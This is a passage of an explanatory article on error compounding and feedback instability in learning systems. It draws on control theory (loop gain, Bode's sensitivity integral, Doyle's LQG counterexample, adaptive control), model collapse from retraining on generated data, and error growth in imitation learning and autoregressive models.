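# Error compounding and feedback instability in learning systems near their performance limits

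## The claim and the arithmetic of feedback

Error compounding is the tendency of mistakes to make later mistakes more likely or larger, so that the total error grows faster than it would if the mistakes were separate. Feedback instability is a related fault in systems whose output affects their later input, where a small disturbance returns larger each time it goes round the loop. Control engineers have worked on such faults since the early days of the telephone amplifier. Learning systems may have the same faults when they act on the results of their earlier choices, train on text that earlier models wrote, or collect data that their decisions have shaped. One thesis holds that a learning system close to its performance limit has little margin to absorb its mistakes, so that errors that would fade in a system further from its limit build up instead.

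A shower with long pipes shows the mechanism. The water feels cold, so the bather turns up the heat. The hot water takes several seconds to arrive, so the bather turns the tap further. Then the water scalds, the bather turns it well down, and the same delay makes it too cold. In *The shower equation*, Budd (2021) writes this as dT/dt = −k·T(t − d), where T is the difference between the water temperature and a comfortable one, d is the delay in seconds, and k measures how strongly the bather reacts. The temperature changes at a rate proportional to the error the bather felt d seconds ago, and in the opposite direction.

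The outcome depends on the product kd. Below 1/e, about 0.37, the water approaches the right temperature smoothly. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, it overshoots and swings, but the swings die away. Above 1.57, they grow. With a delay of five seconds, this happens once a one-degree error makes the bather change the water temperature by more than about 0.31 degrees per second. The bather always adjusts the tap according to how the water feels at that moment, so each correction suits water that left the tap five seconds earlier.

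### Four separate claims

Discussions of the subject tend to run four claims together, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for the rest.

The first is that errors grow over the steps of a task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study a learner that copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. Small errors in copying lead the learner into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it errs more. Its error in use can then far exceed its error on the recordings, typically by a factor that depends on the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

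A second claim concerns successive generations of models, each trained partly or wholly on its predecessor's output. The feedback loop runs through the training set, and a single run of a single model may show no sign of a problem. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models this way in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. Error rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the older data with each model's output, but not when they added the output to the older data.

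Third, small biases may grow when a system's outputs become its data or its reward. This can happen without synthetic text, and even when every record is true. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe a lender whose model learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. They also describe speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the product, so the new recordings come mostly from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse. But Pagan and colleagues find that loops can also reduce a bias, as well as perpetuate or reinforce it.

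The fourth claim is that each of these gets worse close to a performance limit. It could be false even if the other three are true, because a model far below its limit can also drift off course or learn from its own output. Supporting the fourth claim requires comparing the same system nearer to its limit and further from it. It also requires specifying which limit is meant, since delay, data and the size of a training step each set a different one.

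The shower example shows that a system at its performance limit can still be some way from instability. If the limit means the fastest possible settling, the bather reaches it at kd = 1/e, and could react about four times as strongly before the temperature swings began to grow. The size of this margin depends on the loop.

### Open loop, closed loop and loop gain

In the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) define feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other, as the bather and the water do. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the results of its actions and adjusts. An open-loop controller follows its plan whatever the results, like a timer that runs a garden sprinkler even when it rains.

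The machine-learning literature uses "open loop" and "closed loop" in conflicting ways. Pagan and colleagues call any system whose output returns as input a closed loop. In *Closing the Loop*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study language models that forecast a series of numbers by feeding each prediction back in as the basis for the next. They call this open loop because nothing compares the predictions with reality along the way. A reader commenting on the online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* likewise argues that a model that consumes its own output closes the loop only if some evaluation of that output also comes back. A system has a feedback loop whenever its output affects later input, whether or not anything in the loop measures the error and counteracts it. The forecaster is in a feedback loop but still runs open loop, which is close to the worst arrangement because its errors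 return as input and nothing removes them.

Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies an error. Åström and Murray explain the idea by cutting the loop at one point, injecting a signal on one side of the cut, and looking at what arrives on the other. For example, sound from a loudspeaker can reach a microphone and go through the amplifier again. The sound dies out if it comes back quieter each time, but builds into a howl if it comes back louder.

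Gain can also be negative, which means the error returns reversed, as when the bather overcorrects and cold becomes hot. With a gain of −0.5, the error flips and halves on each trip around the loop; with −1.2, it flips and grows. A loop can therefore be unstable even if it always pushes against its error, or stable even if it reinforces it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also emphasizes this point.

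The rule that feedback dies out when the gain is below one and grows when it is above one is exact for a single number fed back in fixed steps. It is only a first guess for real signals, which mix fast and slow components that return with different delays. Åström and Murray work through a loop that is stable even though a certain oscillation returns in step and twelve times larger. Reducing the gain far enough makes that loop unstable. The mathematics behind this surprised the first designers of feedback amplifiers.

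A stability margin measures how much a feedback loop can change before errors start to grow. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can rise, and the delay margin is the extra delay the loop can tolerate. Åström and Murray regard gain margins of 2 to 5 as reasonable. In the simplest loop, a gain of 0.5 gives a gain margin of 2, while a gain of 0.99 gives a margin of about 1.01, which allows the gain to rise by only about one per cent.

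### The recursion

One line of school algebra covers a good part of what follows:

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + b

The error in the next round, e(t+1), is the present error multiplied by the loop gain g, plus a new error b that the system adds every round. If b = 0.01, g = 0.9 and the initial error is zero, the error is 0.01 after one round, 0.019 after two and 0.0271 after three. The increments shrink, and the error levels off where e = g·e + b. For any g between −1 and 1, the error settles at the solution of this equation, b/(1 − g).

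| Loop gain g | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 50 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.159 | 11.6 | none |

Every row has the same fresh error, but if e is a proportion, a one-per-cent bias stays at one per cent in the first row and grows to 100 per cent in the third. We therefore cannot predict the harm from a small bias very well unless we also know g.

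Near one, moreover, tiny changes in g matter a great deal. Going from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the final error by about two per cent, and going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it. Roe (2008), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback in the climate system, shows how this misleads intuition when loops combine. One feedback that multiplies a response by 1.5 and another that doubles it do not give 2.5 or 3 together. They give 6, because the returned fractions, one third and one half, add up to five sixths, and 1/(1 − 5/6) is 6. (Roe reserves the word "gain" for this final multiple; the fraction that returns is what corresponds to g.)

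The formula also makes the fourth claim precise. Suppose that better training halves the fresh error, from 0.01 to 0.005, but raises the loop gain, g, from 0.9. The final error falls if the new gain is below 0.95 and rises if it is above. A system can therefore make fewer mistakes at each step and still end up further off. Whether improvement near a limit actually raises g in this way is an empirical question that the formula can't settle.

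Two recent papers apply the recursion to AI. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model people who pass information to one another while an AI system with a constant bias adds some distortion each round. The loop gain g is α(1 − δ)(1 − μ), where α is how strongly resharing and ranking magnify a distortion, δ is the share that people check or forget, and μ is the share of information that comes from AI. If δ and μ are both 0.1, the gain is 0.97 for α = 1.2 but 1.05 for α = 1.3. A filter that removes 90% of the AI's bias cuts b tenfold but leaves g unchanged, so when g exceeds 1 it only delays the growth. When Bos and Bosi let the AI retrain on what people have come to believe, the filtered output becomes part of the loop, and stronger filtering does lower the gain.

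Zhang and colleagues use the recursion for their forecasters, then feed an estimate of the last error into the next prediction as a correction. In the ideal case, this changes a gain of g to g − 1. A gain of 1.1, which makes errors grow, becomes 0.1, which makes them fade quickly. But a gain of 0.2 becomes −0.8, so a disturbance that would have vanished in a few steps now lingers. Zhang and colleagues present the result as a design guide, not as a guarantee for the full forecasting system.

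### Additive, bounded and exponential growth

"The errors add up" can describe three different patterns. In additive growth, each round adds about the same amount of error and earlier errors neither fade nor multiply, so doubling the number of rounds about doubles the total error. The row for g = 1 shows this pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report it for the simplest mathematical model of retraining in which new data replaces old data.

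Bounded amplification looks similar at first and then levels off. This happens when the gain is below one or when fresh errors shrink quickly enough. In the same simple model, keeping all earlier data makes each new generation add less error than the last. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) gives the resulting upper limit as π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's error, however many generations follow.

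In exponential growth, each round multiplies the existing error by g, so at g = 1.1 the error grows roughly tenfold every 24 rounds once growth is under way. Roe notes that in a real system some other process eventually limits this growth. The model of Bos and Bosi is an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so it stops applying once distortion is large. An exponential result therefore describes how and how soon an error grows out of control, but gives little information about its final size.

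Polynomial growth counts as compounding because it is faster than additive growth, but it is much milder than exponential growth. If error grows with the square of the horizon, for instance, doubling the length of the task multiplies the error by four. Simchowitz and colleagues find that in imitation learning, growth is at most polynomial when the learner picks from discrete options, such as words or chess moves, but can be exponential when its actions are continuous, such as the forces in a robot's joints.

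### What theorems, experiments and field observations can establish

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, and sometimes that is only an upper bound. The open-loop result of Zhang and colleagues, for example, allows exponential growth but doesn't show that it occurs in any forecaster. Changing the assumptions can also reverse the conclusion. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard statistical conditions retraining on accumulated data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but that without some of those conditions collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original data is kept. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. To test whether accumulation helps only by making the training set bigger, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on equally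 large sets of purely synthetic text, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Their language models had at most 125 million parameters, however, and an experiment of that size can't establish the loop gain of a commercial system. Field observation can show that a working product has a feedback loop and how much harm the loop did, but usually without a comparison in which the loop was absent. It also takes time, because the effects of a loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for a while, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, notes. The table above suggests why. After ten rounds, a loop with g = 0.99, which will eventually level off, differs by less than five per cent from one with g = 1, which never will.

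## What control theory proves about performance and stability

A controller that measures an error x at each step and subtracts a fraction k of it follows the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

The loop gain is 1 − k, so k = 1 removes the error in a single step, and no setting can do better. Errors die out for any k between 0 and 2, which gives the best setting a gain margin of 2. (Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss obeys the same rule, and there the step size determines k.)

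Now let the measurement arrive one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

If the error has stood at 1 for two steps and k = 1, it then cycles through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 with a period of six. For other values of k, suppose that the error multiplies by some number z at each step. The rule then gives z² − z + k = 0, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. At k = 1/4 both solutions are 1/2, and the error falls below one per cent of its starting value in ten steps, which is the fastest the delayed loop can settle. With a smaller k, the larger solution rises above 1/2 and the correction takes longer. With a larger k, the solutions are complex numbers and the error swings back and forth, with the size of the swings changing by a factor of √k per step. The swings halve about every 13 steps at k = 0.9 and double about every 15 steps at k = 1.1.

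So the setting that was best without delay is exactly on the stability boundary once the delay is added. Its gain margin of 2 did not indicate this. As with the shower, the best setting for the delayed loop is well short of the boundary, and its k could rise fourfold before reaching it. The problem comes from tuning a controller to the performance limit of a loop slightly simpler than the real one.

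### Bode's sensitivity integral

Even without the delay, the k = 1 controller amplifies some disturbances. Suppose an outside disturbance shifts the output at every step. The controller cancels the shift it measured last time, leaving the present disturbance minus the previous one. This removes a constant disturbance, but if the disturbance alternates between +1 and −1, the output alternates between +2 and −2, twice as large as with no controller. Setting k = 1/4 reduces this amplification from 2 to about 1.14, but a constant disturbance then takes many steps to remove.

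Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, published a general form of this trade-off in 1945. It concerns the sensitivity |S(ω)|, which is the size of a disturbance of frequency ω with the feedback running, divided by its size without feedback. Values below one mean that the feedback helps at that frequency, and values above one mean that it does harm. For a system that is stable without control,

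∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. Suppose a controller reduces disturbances tenfold over a band of width 1. That creates a negative area of size ln 10, about 2.3. If the controller balances it evenly over a band of width 2, the logarithm there must be 1.15, so disturbances in that band are amplified about 3.2 times. A hundredfold reduction offset over the same band would amplify them 10 times. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the controller's designer to a ditch digger and calls the logarithm of the sensitivity "dirt", which the designer can move to other frequencies but never get rid of.

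*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) states the law's conditions for a loop with one input and one output. The loop must be linear, its properties must not change over time, and its response must fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. The feedback must also stabilize the system. The law would not apply to the shower without its delay, because the response would fall off only as the inverse of the frequency, and feedback would then reduce disturbances at every frequency. But real sensors, valves and motors add lags that make the response fall off fast enough for the law to apply.

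When a feedback loop suppresses disturbances at some frequencies and amplifies them at others to compensate, nearly all of the amplification has to occur below a frequency that Stein calls the available bandwidth. Above that frequency, parts bend, computers sample too slowly and the model no longer matches the machine. The frequency axis is infinite, so in principle a designer could spread the amplification so thinly that nobody would notice it. Stein points out that this would require the loop to respond very precisely over a huge range of frequencies, which physical equipment doesn't do.

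Amplification also reduces the stability margin. Grauer defines a combined margin as one divided by the peak value of |S|. This margin measures how near the loop comes to the point where an oscillation would sustain itself. A combined error in strength and timing of roughly a third can make the loop unstable when the peak is 3.2, and roughly a tenth is enough when the peak is 10. If amplification is confined to a fixed frequency band, going from tenfold to hundredfold suppression therefore makes the loop about three times easier to destabilize. This is a provable form of the previous section's fourth claim, and the limit is the available bandwidth. Better hardware raises that limit and restores the margin.

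### Systems that fall over when left alone

For a system that is unstable without control, the integral equals π times the sum of the system's growth rates, where a growth rate of p means that a small error grows as e^(pt). The amplification must then outweigh the reduction. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) also explains this in its account of the trade-off, which is usually called the "waterbed effect".

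Anyone can check this by balancing a stick on a finger. A stick of length L metres with its mass at the top has a growth rate p of √(9.81/L) per second, so a shorter stick falls faster. Stein puts the available bandwidth Ω of a human balancer at 10 to 15 radians per second, or about two cycles per second. The smallest possible peak in sensitivity is e^(πp/Ω). At Ω = 12.5, this is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. Practice changes these figures only if it makes the person's reactions faster.

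Stein applied the same arithmetic to the X-29, an experimental aircraft of the 1980s. In some flight conditions it had a growth rate of 6 per second, so a small pitching error would double in about 0.12 seconds. With an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second and good control wanted at frequencies up to 3 radians per second, the smallest possible peak is about 1.75. Several teams had argued for years over why their designs missed the military standard for stability margins. According to Stein, no design could have met the standard, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed it.

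Grauer, at NASA, used detailed models of the aircraft to confirm the general argument, but not Stein's reasons for the figure of 40 radians per second. Stein had attributed it to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers, but the first bending motions began at about 70 radians per second, and the computers were fast enough. With 70 in the formula, the smallest possible peak would be only about 1.4. The theorem is exact, but the peak it gives depends on an engineer's estimate of the frequency above which the model is no longer accurate.

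The same models allow a comparison of one aircraft nearer to its limit and further from it, all under its normal digital controls:

| Speed (Mach) | Growth rate per second | Peak sensitivity | Factor by which gain can rise | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.51 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 49° |
| 0.70 | 2.86 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 45° |
| 0.90 | 5.12 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 35° |

The phase margin is the extra lag, as a share of a 360-degree cycle, that the loop can take on before it becomes unstable. Every margin shrinks as the aircraft becomes harder to control. Altitude and controller settings also differ between the rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of control difficulty, but the trend agrees with the integral.

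Unstable systems have another weakness, which the integral leaves out because it assumes unlimited control effort. Take x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u, where u must stay between −1 and 1. From x = 0.9, full effort reduces the error to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the next step can bring it to zero. From x = 1.1, the error grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 despite full effort. A loop like this can recover only from errors below a certain size, and its response to small errors doesn't show what that size is. When Stein simulated an X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move, small commands gave ordinary responses, but a slightly larger command sent the aircraft out of control. He cites press reports that this kind of limit caused the 1989 landing crash of a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter.

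### Doyle's counterexample

Controllers in one important class are both optimal in a precise sense and safe. These controllers, called linear quadratic regulators (LQRs), minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. They require a measurement of the full state, meaning every quantity that determines what the system does next. According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), an LQR has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees whenever the weights are positive and the cost has no term that mixes state and control. The strength of its action can also halve, or rise by any factor, without making the loop unstable.

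Engineers can rarely measure a system's full state, so they usually add an estimator, a running copy of the system's equations that predicts the next measurement and corrects itself using the prediction error. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, combining the best estimator with the best regulator gives the best possible controller, called LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that these controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

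His proof is a single example with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the controller's command, y is the only measurement, v is measurement noise of strength 1, and w is a random disturbance of strength σ² that acts on both states at once. The goal is to minimize the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q gives errors more weight. The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The estimator corrects both estimates by d times the error in the predicted measurement, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ²).

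Suppose the actuator delivers m times the command, where the design assumed m = 1. The stability equation for the whole loop then contains the term 1 + (1 − m)·d·f, in which d and f, the two gains that make the controller optimal for its model, multiply the model's error, 1 − m. This term has to stay positive, so m must stay below 1 + 1/(d·f).

| q and σ² | d and f | Rise in actuator strength that guarantees instability |
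|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
| 96 | 12 | 0.69% |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.0096% |

Even the mildest version tolerates very little, and the tolerance goes to zero as the designer asks for smaller errors and allows for larger disturbances. An MIT course warned students more generally that a controller might work very well at the assumed strength and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1 times that strength (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2010).

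The same system shows that the LQR guarantee also has a gap, because it does not ensure that the loop can tolerate any fixed delay. If the controller can measure both states, its gain and phase guarantees hold for every q. But phase margin is measured as a fraction of a cycle, and a controller tuned more aggressively for better performance works at higher frequencies, where cycles are shorter, so a given phase margin allows less delay. The loop can tolerate an extra delay of about 0.27 time units at q = 1, 0.045 at q = 1,000 and 0.0016 at q = 1,000,000.

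Doyle's example shows that optimality does not guarantee a stability margin. It does not show that all optimal controllers are fragile. The margin depends heavily on where the disturbance enters, and in his system it enters both states equally. If it enters only the second state, as the command does, a design for σ² = 1 still tolerates only an 8 per cent rise in the command's strength, but a design for σ² of one million tolerates a sixfold rise. Doyle and Stein published this kind of repair in 1979, and course notes from UC Berkeley (2016) call it loop transfer recovery. The designer deliberately assumes far more disturbance than there is, which increases the margin but means the estimator is no longer optimal for the real noise.

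Learning the controller from experience does not avoid the problem. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, points out that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to raise a reward, converges on Doyle's system to the same LQG controller given enough data, and so has the same poor margins. Adding more random disturbance during training reduced the margins, as did changing the reward to penalize errors more. Randomly varying the strength of the actuator during training worked because it exposed the learner to the kind of error that would otherwise destabilize it. Training against random disturbance does not protect the controller against errors in the model.

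### Controllers that learn while they act

An adaptive controller changes its own settings during use. Course notes from Stanford (2026) list four parts of a common type: a system with unknown parameters, a reference model that specifies the desired output, a feedback rule with adjustable settings, and a mechanism that adjusts them. By about 1980 theorists had proved that several such schemes were stable, provided that the real system differed from the assumed equations only in its parameter values.

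Between 1982 and 1985, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Stein showed what could happen when that assumption was slightly wrong. In their best-known example, the controller is designed for a system with one simple lag, dy/dt = −y + 2u, and adjusts two gains, one on the command and one on the feedback. The desired response requires a feedback gain of 1. If that equation were exact, any positive feedback gain would be stable. The real system has an additional lag about fifteen times faster than the main one, which seems small enough to ignore. With that lag, the loop becomes unstable once the feedback gain passes about 17.

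Nothing in the adjustment rule stops the feedback gain from reaching the stability boundary. The rule raises this gain in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by the output. A small, steady oscillation from outside appears in both factors, so their product contains its square, which is never negative and slowly pushes the feedback gain up. With a constant command, the other gain rises too and keeps the average output on target, so the controller seems to work well for a long time. Then the feedback gain crosses the boundary and the output begins to oscillate violently. A command that oscillates at about 16 radians per second, the frequency at which the real loop becomes unstable, can also cause the instability.

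The creeping gain follows the recursion of the previous section with g = 1, but the amount of drift needed to cause trouble depends on the neglected lag. Stein describes a milder case in aircraft that run several adaptive controllers side by side as a safeguard against failure. Each controller receives slightly different sensor noise, so their settings drift apart, and the differences eventually exceed any threshold for agreement, even when no component has failed.

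Most of the fixes either bring g below one or stop the drift at its source. With leakage, each adjustment also moves the setting slightly back towards a prior guess, so the drift from a constant bias levels off, but a correct setting gets pulled away from its correct value too. A dead zone switches off the adjustment when the error is no larger than the expected noise, which leaves errors of that size uncorrected. Projection keeps each setting within a fixed range, which works if the designer can name a range that is safe and contains the correct value. Engineers can also feed in a command varied enough to identify the correct value of every setting, though this means disturbing the system on purpose.

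### The price of a margin

Robust control starts from the error in the model. The designer specifies a set of possible systems and looks for one controller that gives stability and acceptable performance on all of them. This is the goal as presented in a training workshop at NASA.

The delayed controller from the start of this section gives a small example. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the loop has no delay or one step of delay. Without delay, the error is multiplied by 1 − k at each step. With delay, for k between 1/4 and 1, it shrinks by a factor of √k per step in the long run. The larger of these two factors is smallest when they are equal, at k ≈ 0.38, where both are about 0.62. This controller is stable in either case, but if there is no delay, it needs ten steps to bring the error below one per cent of its initial value, while the k = 1 controller needs only one.

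Such caution has sometimes helped in practice. In the 1970s, MIT and Honeywell worked on controls for NASA's F-8 aircraft. Stein's proposal, labelled the "most conservative" of the candidates, was the only one to pass a flight test, according to *Gunter Stein, control systems and theory expert, dies at 84* (Halpern and Moore, 2026).

The choice of the set matters as much as its size. In *Structured Uncertainties* (2026), from his lectures on feedback, Ben Recht describes a system of interacting loops that tolerates an error of size 2 if the same error affects every loop, but only 0.004 if errors can link one loop to another. Two loops are enough to produce such numbers. Suppose the second loop affects the first with a strength of 250, but the first does not affect the second. A stray return path of strength 0.004 then creates a new loop with a gain of 250 × 0.004 = 1, which tests of each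 loop on its own would never detect.

In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), Recht argues more broadly that if the goal is only to minimize cost, "we get cheap, fragile garbage out". In his view, LQR is the only optimal control problem of any complexity that is both solvable and robust, and for everything else robustness comes from engineering judgement, simulation and years of trials. This goes further than Doyle's result, since designers can recover margins in many LQG problems, as Doyle and Stein showed. But Recht is right that designers must get the margin from something other than the original cost. In an earlier lecture, *Maximum Principles* (2026), he contrasts optimal control, which needs a detailed specification of the system, with simple controllers that work on systems their designers hardly understand.

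Data can replace some of the specification, but a learner may need a lot of it. Ozay (2026), in *Some Fundamental Limitations of Learning for Dynamics and Control*, examined why even linear systems can be hard to learn to stabilize, as measured by the amount of data required. One source of difficulty appears in the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + b·u, where b is either 0.1 or −0.1. The rule u = −kx stabilizes this system only for k between 10 and 30 if b is 0.1, and only for k between −30 and −10 if b is −0.1. No fixed k works for both, so the learner must find out the sign of b while the error doubles at every step. The closer b is to zero, the harder it is to tell the two cases apart through the noise.

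Seiler asks how a learned controller would perform on a system that is hard for any controller. One example has an unstable pole at 2 and a right-half-plane zero at 1, which makes it respond in the wrong direction at first. No linear controller can keep this system's peak sensitivity below 3. More data can bring a learned controller closer to that limit but can't lower it.

All of these results require an equation for the system, and most require it to be linear. Engineers often apply them to nonlinear systems by treating small deviations from a steady state as linear, but this approximation fails when the deviations become large, as they did in the Gripen. Trained networks and retraining pipelines rarely come with an equation that predicts their response to a disturbance, so engineers usually can't compute their margins as Grauer did for the X-29. Recht advises that if a robustness problem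 appears in a simple linear case, engineers shouldn't just hope that it is absent from a harder nonlinear one. They have to test whether it is present, and how large it is, by changing the delay or the gain and observing how the system responds.

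## How errors grow along a sequence of decisions in theory

The simplest theory of errors in long tasks leaves out feedback. It assumes that a system gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting all T steps right is then p^T, which falls below one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99 and at 693 steps when p = 0.999.

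Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made this argument against language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. He called such models "doomed" in slides for a seminar at New York University, PPC Land reported in *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. In posts reproduced on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he says training can reduce the error rate but can't eliminate the problem.

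The algebra is undisputed, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) describes a dispute over whether errors really are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). If errors cluster in certain tasks, a system completes long tasks without an error far more often than the formula predicts. Suppose a system never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is still 0.99, but it completes half of all 693-step tasks without an error, where the formula predicts one in a thousand.

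Recovery changes the result even more. Let a system go off track with probability 0.01 at each step, and let it get back on track with probability 0.1 at each step after that. The share of runs that are off track then follows the recursion for feedback with a gain of 0.89 and a fresh error of 0.01. It levels off at about 9%, however long the task. Without recovery the gain is 0.99 and the share climbs towards 100%. (For a proof, in which every line has to be right, recovery must include going back to repair the wrong line.)

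In the formula without recovery, small changes in p have the largest effect when p is close to 1, as with loop gain. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 moves the halfway point from 35 steps to 69, and raising it to 0.999 moves the halfway point to 693. Experiments are needed to find what values of p real models reach.

The formula p^T, the chance that all T steps succeed, assumes each step carries the same risk whatever happened before, so it does not describe compounding error, despite its exponent. If ε is the error rate 1 − p, the chance of at least one failure is never more than εT. At ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that chance is 9.5%.

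### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Errors can compound in imitation learning because a mistake may take the learner to states that the expert's recordings don't cover. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the learner trains to predict the expert's action from the recorded state. A learner trained on a good driver's recordings sees only the middle of the road, so it has no example of how to steer back if it drifts to the edge.

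Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step on the states that the expert visits, and that a wrong step costs at most 1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on:

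ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to an average of about 5 wrong steps per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes. About nine runs in ten contain no mistakes, and in the rest, half the steps are wrong on average. Ross and Bagnell's bound is εT², which is 10 here, because it also covers a learner that makes all its mistakes at the first step.

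Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor guesses each item of a sequence from the one before. The formula for that example gives 4.7 expected mistakes at these values. The total loss grows no faster than the square of the sequence length because the loss at each step is capped, even for a learner that has gone completely off course.

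Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on recordings of the expert. It then performs the task itself, while the expert notes its own choice of action in each state the learner reaches. The learner adds these notes to the old data, retrains on all of it and repeats the process.

We can see why this helps by replacing the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the run. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Over T steps, these changes add up to at most uTε. If u is 2, because the expert can repair any mistake almost at once, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.2, plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds of training. If a mistake can spoil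 the whole run, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

The ε in this bound is also harder to keep small, because it measures errors on the states that the successive learners visit, and a single learner of the chosen type has to do well on all of them. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT, and an expert has to be available throughout.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all alike and never showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off. In a Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped much less in recognizing handwritten words, where the only input that comes from the learner's own output is the previous letter,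 and accuracy rose from 83.6% of letters to 85.5%.

### Log-loss and the horizon

Fourteen years later, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than εT² suggests if the learner trains on log-loss, the usual objective for language models. The loss for each recorded action is log(1/q), where q is the probability the learner gave to that action. Over a whole run these losses add up to log(1/Q), where Q is the probability the learner gives to the expert's entire sequence of choices. Training on log-loss therefore fits the learner to whole runs, while the older analysis counted errors at separate steps.

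The proof uses the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is acting, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore costs nothing. Foster and colleagues then show that log-loss keeps this chance small if there are enough recordings, whatever their length. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

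8R·ln(2N/δ)/n

where n is the number of recordings, N the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner considers, and R the largest possible total reward. The horizon T does not appear. With N = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is below 0.85% of R for runs of a hundred steps or a million. If the task pays up to 1 at every step, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that in general, even with access to the expert.

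These guarantees require the expert's own policy to be one of the N candidates, and N must not grow with the horizon. Language models meet the second requirement because they use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the guarantees again include a factor of T. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the learner may need many more recordings.

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the relative shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Results for text generation were similar but more mixed. The requirement that the learner be able to represent the expert may be the weak point in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined learners that see less of the situation than their experts do. Its results suggest that misspecification, where no available policy matches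 the expert, may be a more basic cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of recordings.

### Continuous actions

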